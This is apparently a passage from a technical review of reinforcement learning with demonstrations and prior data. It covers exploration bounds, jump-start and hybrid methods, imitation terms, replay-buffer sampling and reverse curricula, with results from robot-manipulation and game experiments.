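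With a guide, the dependence on length becomes polynomial. For $S$ states and $A$ actions, ε-greedy exploration over $T$ episodes leaves a shortfall of order

$$C\, H^{7/3} \left(\frac{SA}{T}\right)^{1/3}$$

The number of episodes needed therefore grows with $C^3 H^7 S A$. If $C$ stays the same, doubling the task length $H$ multiplies this number by 128, whereas doubling $H$ from 50 to 100 steps multiplies $2^H$ by more than a quadrillion.

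However, $C$ can itself be exponential in the length. In the toy lock with 5 options per joint, the coefficient is one divided by the guide's chance of reaching the last step:

| Guide's accuracy per joint | 10 steps, one joint | 10 steps, two joints | 100 steps, one joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random (20%) | 2 million | 3.8 trillion | about $10^{69}$ |
| 80% | 7.5 | 56 | 3.9 billion |
| 99% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

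An 80% clone is an excellent guide for 10 steps but useless for 100. States taken directly from successful demonstrations avoid this problem because they give $C = 1$ for any task length and any number of joints. Neither approach removes the factor $A$, which is $5^d$ for $d$ joints. Covering the right states, like using a hand-designed curriculum, therefore stops the search from growing exponentially with task length, but it still grows exponentially with the number of joints.

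The theorem requires only that the guide reach the right states, even if it chooses bad actions there. But the proof covers a simplified algorithm, equivalent to PSDP, that learns one step at a time, starting from the last, and leaves later steps unchanged. It does not cover the experiments, in which Uchendu and colleagues used Q-learning to update the learner's behaviour at all steps.

They tested the method on a simulated robot arm that learns to grasp from camera images, with a reward only for lifting an object. The table compares the method with behavioral cloning, with an off-policy learner (QT-Opt) that had the demonstrations in its replay buffer, and with AW-Opt, which combines imitation and reinforcement learning.

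| Task and number of demonstrations | Cloning | QT-Opt | AW-Opt | QT-Opt with jump start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any object, 20 | 19% | 0% | 33% | 91% |
| Any object, 2,000 | 40% | 92% | 93% | 93% |
| One specified object, 20 | 5% | 29% | 44% | 54% |
| One specified object, 2,000 | 30% | 15% | 42% | 52% |
| One specified object, 20,000 | 48% | 27% | 55% | 55% |

A guide that succeeded 19% of the time was enough to train a policy that succeeded 91% of the time, which fits the theory. Learning was also much better with a guide trained to pick up any object than with no guide, even though that guide lifted the specified object only 5% of the time. Guided learning's advantage over AW-Opt disappeared once demonstrations were plentiful.

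Uchendu's team also tried choosing the handover point at random in each episode. Final grasping performance was about the same, so they suggest that good states matter more than the order in which the learner meets them. Their maze results were less consistent. In one experiment, a simulated four-legged "ant" with only 10,000 recorded transitions to learn from scored 73 with the ordered handover and 39 with the random one.

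Jump starts can also make learning worse. On a door-opening task for a robot hand, with the full dataset of 100,000 transitions, the base algorithm scored 50 alone and 29 with a jump start. A guide that stood still would impede learning until the curriculum ended. *Rocket Landing Control with Random Annealing Jump Start Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that changes to the handover point can disrupt training enough to undo what the policy has learned.

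### Combining recorded data with new experience

Hybrid learning does not need restarts or a guide. In *Hybrid RL*, Song, Zhou and colleagues (2022) give the learner a fixed set of recorded transitions and let it collect more from the task's normal start. Their algorithm, Hy-Q, repeatedly fits a critic to both sets, takes the actions with the highest estimated values and adds the new transitions to the collected set, without using an exploration bonus.

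Song's team describe two outcomes for each round. If the critic is accurate on both the recorded data and the states its own policy visits, that policy is at least as good as any policy the recordings cover. Otherwise, the policy has reached states where the critic is wrong, and the new data corrects it. In environments with a simple enough structure, this can happen only a limited number of times.

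A small example shows why recordings alone can fail. From state A, going left leads to B, where every action gives a reward of 1. Going right leads to C, where one action gives a reward of 1 and the other gives nothing. The recordings cover A and B, the only states an optimal policy needs to visit. But a critic that is wrong about which action is rewarded in C fits the recordings as well as a correct critic does. Since both routes seem to lead to a reward of 1, the learner may go right and then choose the wrong action. By visiting C during training, the learner can find out which action is rewarded there.

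The number of transitions Hy-Q needs grows with $C^2 H^3 d$, where $d$ measures the complexity of the environment. Here $C$ compares the critic's errors under the good policy with its errors on the recorded data. It can be finite even when the plain ratio of visits is infinite, provided that a critic that is accurate on recorded states is also accurate on similar ones. The main version of the bound does not depend on the number of actions, but the recordings have to cover the good policy's actions as well as its states.

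Song and colleagues tested this on a lock with 100 steps and 10 actions. On a dataset that contained the right states with random actions, cloning failed, and so did a method that learns only from recordings. Hy-Q solved the lock with 500,000 recorded transitions and at most 25 million new ones. Each right action appears in about a tenth of the records for its state, so the plain ratio is about 10, compared with $10^{100}$ for random play. On the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, Hy-Q used 100,000 recorded transitions, half of them from random play, and learned about ten times faster than a leading exploration method.

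*On The Statistical Complexity of Offline Decision-Making* (2025) criticises the Hy-Q bound because it gets arbitrarily worse as the recordings do, when a learner could simply ignore bad data. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Augmenting Online RL with Offline Data is All You Need*, avoid this. With $N_0$ recorded episodes and $N_1$ new ones, their learner's shortfall is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{N_0/C + N_1}}$$

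They prove a lower bound that matches it up to constants and logarithmic factors. Their $C$ measures how much harder it is to estimate the best policy's return from the recordings than to estimate the recorded policy's return. By this formula, 100 perfect demonstrations are as useful as 100 of the learner's own episodes, while 100 demonstrations with $C = 10$ are as useful as 10.

Huang's result seems to conflict with the exponential savings from a jump start because the two results use different baselines. Huang's learner already explores optimistically, while Uchendu's baseline acts at random until it succeeds. The theory therefore predicts exponential savings only over naive exploration, which most deep reinforcement learning algorithms still use.

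The formula also assumes that the recordings come from the learner's own environment. *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs* (2026) shows that when they come from a somewhat different one, their value depends on both their coverage and how much the two environments differ.

### Losing coverage during training

Good coverage at the start of training does not guarantee good coverage later. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies this for language models and defines coverage as the average number of answers a model must generate to produce one of the best answers. A model that succeeds 1% of the time on every problem therefore has a coverage of 100.

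In one constructed case, the initial coverage is 6 or better, yet REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, needs exponentially many updates as the target gets closer to optimal. The average reward rises throughout, but the policy shifts probability to good but suboptimal answers, and the best answer becomes exponentially rare. This happens even with exact gradients, so more samples per update would not fix it. Kakade and Langford had earlier found a similar problem in a two-state task. As the policy learned to stay in one state, the share of time it spent in the other fell from 20% to one part in ten million, and learning stalled.

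A common safeguard is to penalize the policy for moving away from the starting model. Huang and colleagues prove that this can fail, because a penalty weak enough to allow a near-optimal policy is also too weak to protect the best answers. They instead penalize distance from a recent version of the policy and update that version regularly. The penalty can then be strong, because each stage only has to make a small improvement. Their full guarantees apply to models that learn on top of fixed features, not to networks where every layer changes.

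### How an approximate value function prunes the search

Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, ask how much a rough guess at the value function can save. They assume a guess $\tilde V(s)$ and a factor $\beta \ge 1$ such that the true optimal value satisfies

$$V^*(s) \le \beta\, \tilde V(s) \quad \text{for every state } s$$

The learner is optimistic, adding a bonus for each action that shrinks as it tries the action more often. The guessed value function $\tilde V$ makes this bonus smaller where little reward is available and caps the learner's value estimate in each state at $\beta \tilde V(s)$.

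Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a corridor with the goal to the left. The best possible return is 0.8, and the guess for the right-hand side is 0.3. If $\beta = 2$, the ceiling on the right is 0.6. The optimistic estimate for going left stays at 0.8 or above, so the agent soon stops going right and never has to explore that half. If $\beta = 3$, the ceiling is 0.9, so the agent cannot rule out the right-hand side.

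The main term in the bound on total lost reward grows with the square root of the number of states left after this pruning, rather than the square root of the total number of states. In simulated mazes, the savings were large in a corridor where half the space was useless and small in one that led only towards the goal. Modest errors in the guess made little difference, but large ones slowed learning. The researchers made their guesses by distorting the true value function, which an engineer would not have.

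The theorem's setting also differs from everyday reward shaping, in which engineers usually add the shaping terms to the reward and run an algorithm such as PPO, without bonuses or ceilings. The theorem therefore does not contradict the finding by Jeon's team that potentials barely sped up humanoid running.

### What the prior knowledge must get right

| Prior knowledge | What must be right | What can be wrong |
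|---|---|---|
| Restart states (Kakade and Langford) | They include all the states a good policy needs | Many can be useless |
| Guide policy (Uchendu and colleagues) | It reaches those states often enough | Its actions once there |
| Recorded transitions (Song and colleagues) | They include a good policy's states and actions | Much of the other data |
| Approximate values (Gupta and colleagues) | The ceiling is high enough in every state | The exact values below it |

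Demonstrations only have to be right along one good route, whereas a value estimate has to be right everywhere. If the estimate's upper bound is too low at one necessary state, the learner may prune the route to the goal. Unlike a demonstration, though, a good value estimate still guides the learner after it leaves the demonstrated route.

All of these guarantees are harder to apply with neural networks. A robot with continuous joint angles hardly ever revisits a state, so the coefficient for a finite set of recordings is infinite if the definition is taken literally. Coverage then depends on the network producing similar outputs for nearby states. Counting visits, as Gupta's algorithm does, also stops working because states so rarely repeat.

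Hy-Q's theorem requires Bellman completeness, meaning that the set of possible critics must contain the exact result of updating any critic in it. A larger network does not guarantee this, because each function it adds has an update that the set must also contain. Hy-Q still worked with neural networks in both of Song's experiments, so the condition may be stricter than practice requires.

A poor critic can also make a policy lose good coverage it already has. Uchendu and colleagues trained a policy to a medium level and then continued with a new, untrained critic. Performance collapsed because the critic's early estimates were poor, and training on them moved the policy away from behaviour that had been working.

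## Demonstrations in the policy update and the replay buffer

When a recording includes actions, the training algorithm can use it directly. A learner can copy the recorded actions before reinforcement learning begins, continue copying them while it learns from reward, and copy them less as it improves. It can also store the recordings in its replay buffer and train the critic on them. Most systems combine several of these methods because the simplest approach, cloning followed by ordinary reinforcement learning, often destroys the cloned policy.

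### Cloning first and fine-tuning afterwards

Nair and colleagues tried the simple approach of cloning the demonstrations on their block-stacking task and then training the policy further with hindsight relabelling and DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), an off-policy algorithm. The extra training did not raise the best success rates above those of cloning alone, which were 65% for two blocks and 1% for three.

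The cause lies in how DDPG changes the policy. The reward trains only the critic. The policy network, also called the actor, then moves in whatever direction raises the critic's estimate:

$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \mathbb{E}_s\Big[\nabla_a Q(s,a)\big|_{a=\pi_\theta(s)}\; \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s)\Big]$$

Suppose the cloned policy grips the block firmly by closing the fingers to a gap of 4 cm. An untrained critic outputs arbitrary values, so its estimate may rise as the gap widens. Policy updates then keep widening the gap. Soon the arm never grips the block, so it earns no reward that could correct the critic.

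Nair's team found that this ruined the cloned weights in the first epoch of training. Their table gives each run's best success rate, so the 65% and 1% probably predate the damage. Their attempt to train the critic on stored data beforehand also failed, because that data included none of the current policy's behaviour.

### An imitation term during reinforcement learning

Their solution was to imitate and learn from reward at the same time. Each update draws 1,024 transitions from the agent's own replay buffer and 128 from a second buffer that holds the demonstrations. The critic trains on all of them. On the demonstrated transitions, the actor also has to reduce its squared distance from the recorded actions:

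$$L_{BC} = \sum_{i=1}^{N_D} \lVert \pi(s_i) - a_i \rVert^2$$

The actor's full update follows the direction

$$\lambda_1 \nabla J - \lambda_2 \nabla L_{BC}, \qquad \lambda_1 = 0.001,\quad \lambda_2 = 1/128$$

The pull towards the demonstrated action grows with the policy's distance from it, so a wrong critic can shift the policy only a little. If both terms acted on one state with equal sampling, they would balance at a distance of $\lambda_1/2$ times the critic's slope. Even with a steep slope of 50, that distance is 0.025, on a scale where each action might run from −1 to 1.

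A correct critic can't move the policy far either. If the demonstrator fumbled, the policy has to fumble as well. Nair and colleagues therefore added what they call a Q-filter, which applies the imitation term only where the critic gives the demonstrated action a higher value than the policy's own:

$$L_{BC} = \sum_{i=1}^{N_D} \lVert \pi(s_i) - a_i \rVert^2 \;\mathbb{1}\big[\,Q(s_i, a_i) > Q(s_i, \pi(s_i))\,\big]$$

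If the demonstrator lets go of a block too early, the critic might estimate a value of −30 for letting go and −18 for the policy's choice, so the imitation term is off in that state. A moment earlier, the estimates might have been −12 for the demonstrated grip and −20 for the policy's choice, so the term is on there. The demonstrations therefore lose influence state by state as the policy improves on them, without a hand-written schedule. The drawback is that the filter depends on the critic, which is least reliable early in training, when imitation matters most.

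### Stacking blocks with 100 demonstrations

The simulated arm in these experiments has seven joints, but the policy outputs only four numbers, three for where the gripper should go and one for the gap between the fingers. A conventional controller works out the joint movements. This keeps the action space small, which makes the task easier to learn.

A person recorded 100 demonstrations of building a six-block tower, and the researchers cut these down for shorter towers. They discarded more than half of what they recorded, mostly because the tower fell when the gripper released a block. The bottom block starts in place, so a tower of three needs two placements, with 50 time steps allowed for each.

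The sparse reward is 1 if every block is in position and 0 otherwise. For taller towers, Nair's team also used a "step" reward that rises by 1 for each block placed correctly.

| Task and reward | Imitation term and demonstration buffer | Same, with resets | Cloning | No demonstrations | Cloning, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 blocks, sparse | 99% | 97% | 65% | 0% | 65% |
| 3 blocks, sparse | 99% | 89% | 1% | 0% | 1% |
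| 4 blocks, sparse | 1% | 54% | – | – | – |
| 4 blocks, step | 91% | 73% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 blocks, step | 49% | 50% | – | – | – |
| 6 blocks, step | 4% | 32% | – | – | – |

The three-block result is the strongest, because neither demonstrations nor reward alone was enough to solve the task, while training with both solved it almost every time. It is also the best supported, with five training runs per method. The four- and five-block tasks had two runs per method, and the six-block task had one. The table gives the median across runs, which for two runs is their average, so the 54% could come from two mediocre runs or from one good and one bad.

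For a reset, the simulator picks a random moment from a random demonstration, starts the episode there and sets the demonstration's final state as the goal. Resets were decisive for stacking four blocks with a sparse reward, where the agent otherwise has to make three placements before it gets any reward. On easier versions, they lowered the final success rate. Nair and colleagues suggest that this happened because resets shift the training data towards late states and inflate the critic's estimates, since an agent that often starts with a partly built tower collects more reward than it will from the real start. Even on the tall towers, the agent began improving sooner without resets, but it then tended to stop before the tower was finished.

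Without hindsight relabelling, the success rate on three blocks was always zero, so the demonstrations were not enough on their own. Without the imitation term, but with the demonstrations still in the buffer, learning took about twice as long on three blocks and failed on longer tasks. With four blocks and the step reward, the agent trained without this term placed one block and then stopped. Placing another would have earned more, but reaching over the tower risked knocking down the block already in place. Nair's team describe this as another case of a learner stuck in a local optimum of a shaped reward. The imitation term helped the agent escape that optimum by pushing the policy to keep building.

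The Q-filter sped up learning to stack three blocks but had mixed results on taller towers, possibly because the step reward gave enough guidance there that flawed demonstrations mattered less.

This study only partly supports replacing shaping with demonstrations. Demonstrations replaced shaping for up to three blocks, and sometimes for four when combined with resets. For five and six blocks, the researchers combined demonstrations with a very coarse staged reward. On simpler tasks from earlier work, the method learned to push a block four times faster than hindsight relabelling alone and to slide a puck twice as fast. It also learned to pick up a block, which relabelling alone never did. An earlier team had solved the picking-up task by starting half the episodes with the block already in the gripper, which made it the easiest of the three tasks. This takes less effort than collecting 100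 demonstrations, but an engineer must find one starting position from which any goal is reachable, and a task with several blocks may have no such position.

### Fading the imitation out on a 24-joint hand

In *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated five-fingered hand with 24 joints to move a ball to a target, drive in a nail with a hammer, open a latched door, and turn a pen it was holding to a given orientation. They used 25 successful demonstrations for each task.

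Their method, DAPG (demonstration-augmented policy gradient), is on-policy. On-policy algorithms cannot simply add recordings to their training batches. PPO, for example, scales each update by how much more probable an action has become since the policy chose it, and a recording of a human has no such original probability, as *DexArena* (2026), a benchmark for robot hands, points out. DAPG instead starts from a cloned policy and adds a separate cloning gradient to each update:

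$$g = g_{\text{own}} + w\, g_{\text{demo}}, \qquad g_{\text{demo}} = \sum_{(s,a)\in D} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

The term $g_{\text{own}}$ is the ordinary policy gradient. It comes from the policy's own episodes and makes actions with a positive advantage more probable. The term $g_{\text{demo}}$ makes the actions in the demonstrations $D$ more probable, with the weight

$$w = 0.1 \times 0.95^{k} \times A_{\max}$$

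where $k$ counts the updates so far and $A_{\max}$ is the largest advantage among the policy's own recent actions. Each demonstrated action starts out with a tenth of the weight of the best action in the current batch. The factor $0.95^k$ halves this about every 14 updates, leaving 7% of it by update 52. Early on, the demonstrated actions are probably better than the policy's own. Later they may not be, and by then they barely affect the update.

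Cloning alone usually failed on these tasks. A cloned policy for the hammer task often picked up the hammer but seldom swung it near the nail. If the demonstrations were used only to initialize the policy, the recorded swing would help little, because the policy might well have drifted away from it by the time it learned to hold the hammer properly. Keeping the cloning term during training preserves what the demonstrations show about the swing until the policy reaches that stage.

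The table gives the simulated robot time needed to reach a 90% success rate. Each update uses 200 attempts of two seconds each.

| Task | DAPG, sparse reward | No demonstrations, shaped reward | No demonstrations, sparse reward | Speed-up over shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a ball | 5.77 hours | 98 hours | never | 17× |
| Hammering a nail | 6.1 hours | 50 hours | never | 8× |
| Opening a door | 4.67 hours | 16.2 hours | never | 3.5× |
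| Turning a pen | 3.33 hours | 96 hours | 322 hours | 29× |

The paper's text reports an almost 30-fold speed-up for moving a ball, but its own figures give 17. The 29-fold speed-up is for the pen task, where it is hardest to interpret. People could not demonstrate this task well in virtual reality because they could not feel the pen, so Rajeswaran and colleagues took the demonstrations from a policy that they had trained for many iterations with a well-shaped reward. This moved the reward shaping to an earlier stage without removing it, and the 3.33 hours exclude the time spent training that policy. The pen task is also the only one of the four that a learner can solve from a sparse reward alone.

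The other three tasks are better evidence because people supplied the demonstrations and sparse rewards alone never worked. DAPG still learned several times faster than training with a hand-written reward, and its movements were more natural. On the ball task, it also coped better with changes in the object's size and mass, whereas training with the shaped reward tended to overfit to a single object. When the researchers trained on many objects at once, DAPG still produced a robust policy in the time it had needed to master one object, but training with the shaped reward did not.

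The policies generalized less well to ball positions outside the training area. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Corrective Demonstrations and a Low-Cost Sensor* (2022) repeated the ball task with the original demonstrations. Success was above 95% when the ball was inside the 30 cm wide area used in training, but 69% over a 50 cm wide area of the table. All of these results come from simulation, though *Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) used DAPG on real hands.

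Fading the imitation term matters for another reason if the learner stops using the original recordings. *Freeze, Don't Clone* (2026) describes how an imitation term left on after the recordings are discarded copies the policy's own recent behaviour. The agent's actions become less varied, and it stays in an ever smaller part of the environment. The critic then trains on nearly identical transitions, and its value estimates no longer distinguish good states from bad ones. Switching the term off when the recordings were discarded kept the agent exploring widely.

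### Demonstrations in the replay buffer

An off-policy learner can also treat a demonstration as experience, so that its critic learns from successes before the agent has had any.

Hester, Vecerik and colleagues, in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, applied this to Atari video games. Their algorithm, DQfD, trains a critic on human play before the agent acts at all. It has no separate policy network, since the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated value. This creates a problem during pretraining. The recordings show one action in each state, while the game offers up to 18. The estimates for the other actions stay arbitrary, and because Q-learning updates towards the highest value in the next state, arbitrary high values spread through the whole critic. DQfD prevents this with a margin loss:

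$$J_E = \max_a \big[\,Q(s,a) + \ell(a_E, a)\,\big] - Q(s, a_E)$$

Here $a_E$ is the demonstrated action, and $\ell$ is zero for that action and positive for every other action. Suppose the margin is 1, the demonstrated action has a value of 3, and the best alternative has a value of 2.5. The loss is then $(2.5 + 1) - 3 = 0.5$, and training pushes the two values apart until the gap reaches 1.

During play, the agent's new transitions overwrite its own old ones but never the demonstrations. The algorithm samples a transition more often when the critic's last prediction for it was badly off, and it slightly raises the sampling priority of demonstrations, so the proportion of demonstrations in the updates adjusts automatically. Over the first million steps, DQfD scored higher than the same kind of learner without demonstrations in 41 of 42 games, and that learner took 83 million steps on average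 to catch up. DQfD also beat the best human demonstration in 14 games, so its margin loss evidently doesn't always prevent the agent from improving on the demonstrator. Nair and colleagues object that it can, because the loss always ranks the demonstrated action first.

*Leveraging Demonstrations for Deep Reinforcement Learning on Robotics Problems with Sparse Rewards* (Vecerik, Hester and colleagues, 2017) dropped the imitation term. Its method, DDPGfD, keeps the demonstrations permanently in DDPG's replay buffer and samples surprising transitions more often. It also updates the critic partly from the rewards over several steps at once. Each demonstration contained only one rewarded transition, and ordinary updates would move its value back only one step at a time.

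Their tasks involved inserting a peg, a computer drive, a flexible clip and a cable. Shaping went wrong in early experiments, when a reward for getting the plug closer to its final position led the arm to press against the outside of the socket and stay there without finding the opening. The researchers then wrote a more careful reward, with one phase for lining up with the opening and another for pushing in, and tuned its weights by hand.

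With the shaped reward, DDPG without demonstrations solved all four tasks. DDPGfD did better on every task, and it did nearly as well with a sparse reward as with the shaped one. Recording 100 demonstrations took 10 to 15 minutes of robot time per task. A single demonstration was enough to learn the clip task, and the benefit of adding more shrank between 50 and 100 demonstrations.

The success did not carry over to the 24-joint hand. Rajeswaran's team tested DDPGfD on their four tasks, and DAPG mastered each of them well before DDPGfD showed any progress. The underlying algorithm may be the cause, since plain DDPG could not learn those tasks even with shaped rewards and extensive tuning.

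### How demonstrations change what the agent tries

An agent that learns faster may have explored better, or it may have learned more from the same experience. Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2019) looked at the exploration itself in *Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems*. They built eight tasks in a simulated first-person 3D world, with layouts, shapes and colours that change every episode. In one task, the agent has to find a bat, knock a ball off a pedestal, carry the ball to a sensor and walk through the door that opens. It gets a reward only for the apple behind the door.

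The R2D3 agent combines Q-learning, a network with memory and a separate buffer of 100 demonstrations per task. It learned six of the eight tasks and reached or beat human performance on four. Cloning learned none of the tasks. Two other versions of the agent, one without demonstrations and one without memory, also learned none, even after at least 10 billion steps in the environment.

On a task where the agent must push a block onto a sensor, R2D3 began to learn from reward only after about 20 billion steps. At 5 billion steps, the agent without demonstrations was still wandering at random, while R2D3 spent its time in the middle of the room and moved the blocks much more. On the bat task, R2D3 quickly learned to pick up and raise the bat. The agent without demonstrations rarely touched the bat, and did so even less as training went on. So the demonstrations affected what the agent tried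 before it had received any reward itself.

R2D3 also learned behaviour that was not in the demonstrations. The demonstrators solved one task by stacking two blocks to keep a sensor active, but R2D3 found a bug that kept it active without the stack.

The share of each training batch that came from demonstrations mattered a great deal. The best share was very small but above zero. Gulcehre and colleagues suggest that larger shares made the agent overfit to the demonstrations, which could not cover all possible layouts.

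### Equal sampling

RLPD (reinforcement learning with prior data), which became the standard baseline, uses a far larger share of recorded data. Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023) present it in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*. It draws half of every batch from the recorded data and half from the agent's own. The policy and critic start from random weights, and the algorithm uses no imitation term or resets.

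Another approach is to load the recordings into the agent's own buffer. A set of 5,000 recorded transitions makes up 1% of the buffer once the agent has collected another 495,000, and its influence keeps shrinking. Equal sampling keeps the recordings at 50% of each training batch. In the team's tests on a pen task with few demonstrations, equal sampling helped the agent explore. On a door task, the agent explored equally well with both approaches, but equal sampling gave more stable results.

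Equal sampling was not enough by itself. Added to a standard off-policy algorithm, it often led to runaway value estimates. The recordings cover few actions, the critic guesses at the rest, and the policy seeks out the actions with the highest guesses. Those guesses then enter the targets for the next update and push the values up further. Existing remedies mostly penalise unfamiliar actions, which discourages exploration. Ball's team used layer normalisation instead, which rescales the critic's internal features $\psi(s,a)$ to a fixed length. If $w$ are the weights of the final layer, then

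$$|Q(s,a)| = |w^\top \mathrm{relu}(\psi(s,a))| \le \lVert w \rVert\, \lVert \psi(s,a) \rVert \le \lVert w \rVert$$

The estimated value of an action, even an unfamiliar one, cannot exceed the size of the critic's final-layer weights. The agent can still try the action and learn its value. RLPD also trains ten critics at once and updates them many times per step, so value estimates spread back through the recordings quickly.

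RLPD was tested on three sparse-reward tasks with the same 24-joint hand that DAPG used. In the hardest version, which kept only 22 human demonstrations out of 500 recorded trajectories, RLPD still beat earlier methods that had used the full data. Without layer normalisation, it made no progress on any of the three tasks. With the full data, its score on door opening was 2.5 times the best earlier result.

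This suggests that the buffer-only agent in the block-stacking study may have failed because its critic was poor. If so, a better critic would reduce the need for an imitation term, but the tasks differ too much to be sure. The disagreement over the right share of demonstrations is also hard to settle. RLPD was not very sensitive to the ratio, and 50% was the best compromise across its tasks, but those tasks vary less between episodes than the 3D worlds where R2D3 needed a tiny share.

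### Protecting a good clone

RLPD starts from scratch even when cloning the same data would give a policy that already works. In *XQCfD*, Palenicek, Vogt and colleagues (2026) show how much extra training this can require. They tested 11 simulated manipulation tasks with sparse rewards, mostly with 200 demonstrations each, and trained every method ten times. On the hand tasks, other methods needed between 100,000 and a million steps to match the cloned policy. Starting from the clone did not help if the critic was randomly initialized, because the policy soon lost its skill, as it had in the block-stacking study nine years earlier. Learners could often recover if the buffer contained demonstrations, but never did without them.

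XQCfD clones the policy, pretrains the critic on the same demonstrations and samples equally from both buffers. It also penalises the policy for moving away from the clone $\pi_{BC}$:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_s\Big[\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\,Q(s,a) \;-\; \alpha\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\Vert\,\pi_{BC}(\cdot|s)\big)\Big]$$

KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. For a fixed critic $Q$, the best policy under a KL penalty of weight $\alpha$ is proportional to $\pi_{BC}(a|s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}$, where $\pi_{BC}$ is the policy cloned from demonstrations. Suppose the clone picks a good grip 80% of the time and a bad one 20%, and the critic wrongly rates the bad grip higher by 1. With $\alpha = 1$, the bad grip's share rises to 40%. With $\alpha = 0.1$, it rises to 99.98%. A strong penalty limits the damage from an inaccurate critic, but also the improvement once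 the critic is right.

In states far from any demonstration, a cloned network's output is arbitrary, so there is no reason to keep the policy close to it. XQCfD uses a network designed to spread its actions almost evenly in unfamiliar states. The penalty for straying from this network then encourages copying near the demonstrations and random exploration elsewhere.

XQCfD improved on the clone in all 11 tasks with little initial loss of performance. On a task of picking up a can, the best competing methods needed about a million more steps to reach the same level. The advantage depended on how good the clone was. On two tasks where cloning succeeded only 20–30% of the time, XQCfD did little better than the same algorithm with demonstrations only in the buffer. Removing the penalty caused complete failure on six tasks and made no difference on the five with weak clones. An imitation term therefore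 seems to matter most when the clone is good, and putting demonstrations in the replay buffer may be enough when it is weak.

Stacking three blocks was the hardest task. Even with 1,000 demonstrations, XQCfD improved on cloning by only 10%, though every other method scored zero. The 99% from the earlier block-stacking study is not directly comparable, because that study set up the task differently and relied on hindsight relabelling.

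Researchers disagree about whether to pretrain the critic. *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that long training on recordings biases a critic, and recommends starting with a new one and warming it up briefly. *Posterior Optimization with Clipped Objective for Bridging Efficiency and Stability* (2026) describes a method that freezes the cloned policy until the critic has learned to evaluate it. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), a critic pretrained on 64 tasks started well ahead of a randomly initialized one on new scenes and objects, but lost its lead within one round of training and then fell behind.

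Other methods avoid the problem by leaving the clone unchanged. Imitation-bootstrapped reinforcement learning, which *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions* (2026) uses as a baseline, trains a second policy beside the clone. Each policy proposes an action, and the agent takes the one with the higher estimated value. This applies the Q-filter's idea to the choice of action instead of the loss. *Task-Space Imitation Guidance for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two more methods of this kind. ResFiT learns corrections to add to the clone's actions. DSRL uses a frozen clone that turns random noise into actions, and learns which noise to feed into it.

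### Changing the mix and spreading value faster

Equal sampling is still common, including in systems that train on real robots, but several groups have tried to improve on a fixed ratio. *ROAD* (2026) criticises fixed ratios for ignoring the task and the stage of training, and proposes learning the mix. *Adaptive Replay Buffer for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) favours whole trajectories that resemble the current policy's behaviour. When a real robot learns from simulator recordings, which get the physics slightly wrong, *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026) starts with equal shares of simulated and real data and gradually moves to real data only.

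Another objection is that nearly all transitions in a successful demonstration have a reward of zero, so the critic learns little from them at first. Basiri Azad and Boedecker (2025), in *Fill in the Blanks*, found that equal sampling helped little on two simple control tasks with sparse rewards. Their method, SODA, computes the values directly. If a demonstration reaches a reward of 1 after $T$ steps, the state at step $t$ gets the value $\gamma^{T-t}$. A state 100 steps from success gets 0.37 at a discount of 0.99, which an untrained critic can learn at once, but 0.006 at a discount of 0.95, which is easily lost in the noise of the network's estimates. SODA learned the tasks from as few as one demonstration, but the evidence is limited to three runs per setting on simple tasks. Ball and colleagues had also found equal sampling weak without their changes to the critic, so its weakness here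 is not strong evidence against RLPD as a whole.

Action chunking, already common in cloning, speeds up the same process. *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking* (2025) applies it to a learner that starts from recorded data, so that the critic evaluates a short sequence of actions instead of one. With sequences of five actions, value from a success 100 steps away reaches the start in 20 updates instead of 100. Chunking also changes exploration. In the first 1,000 steps on a simulated manipulation task, the chunked agent moved its gripper more smoothly and reached a wider range of states than the same agent choosing one action at a time. *Adaptive Q-Chunking for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varies the length of the sequence from state to state, since a long sequence helps when the gripper is crossing open space but can be harmful when it is about to touch something.

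## Starting episodes from demonstrated states

A demonstration passes through states that a learner would otherwise have to reach by chance. In a simulator, an episode can start from any of them. The software loads the saved joint angles, speeds and object positions, and the policy acts from there. This state reset requires the recorded states but not the recorded actions, so the policy can finish the task better than the demonstrator did.

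### How a reverse curriculum works

Suppose a simulator has saved every state from one successful demonstration of lifting a block. A reverse curriculum first starts all episodes near the end of the demonstration, with the block almost at its target height. Once the policy succeeds reliably from there, the starting point moves back to the moment when the fingers have just closed around the block. It keeps moving back until it reaches the beginning of the demonstration.

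In the toy lock, a reverse curriculum reduces exploration as much as the earlier hand-designed curriculum, because each stage again has only one unknown step. The hand-designed curriculum needs a separate reward for each stage because it works forwards, and a learner that has made only the first two moves has not opened the lock. The reverse curriculum takes its stages from the demonstration, and each one ends in success at the real task, so the sparse reward is enough.

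With $d$ joints, a stage takes $5^d$ attempts:

| Joints | Random search from the normal start | One reverse stage | All 10 stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8 million | 5 | 50 |
| 2 | 95 trillion | 25 | 250 |
| 7 | about $10^{49}$ | 78,125 | 781,250 |
| 24 | about $10^{168}$ | $6 \times 10^{16}$ | $6 \times 10^{17}$ |

Like other curricula, resets do not remove the exponential growth with the action dimension. If the last row applied literally, learning with a 24-joint hand would be infeasible. But tasks for a real hand are less strict than the lock, since many different finger movements will push down a door handle.

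### Early reverse curricula

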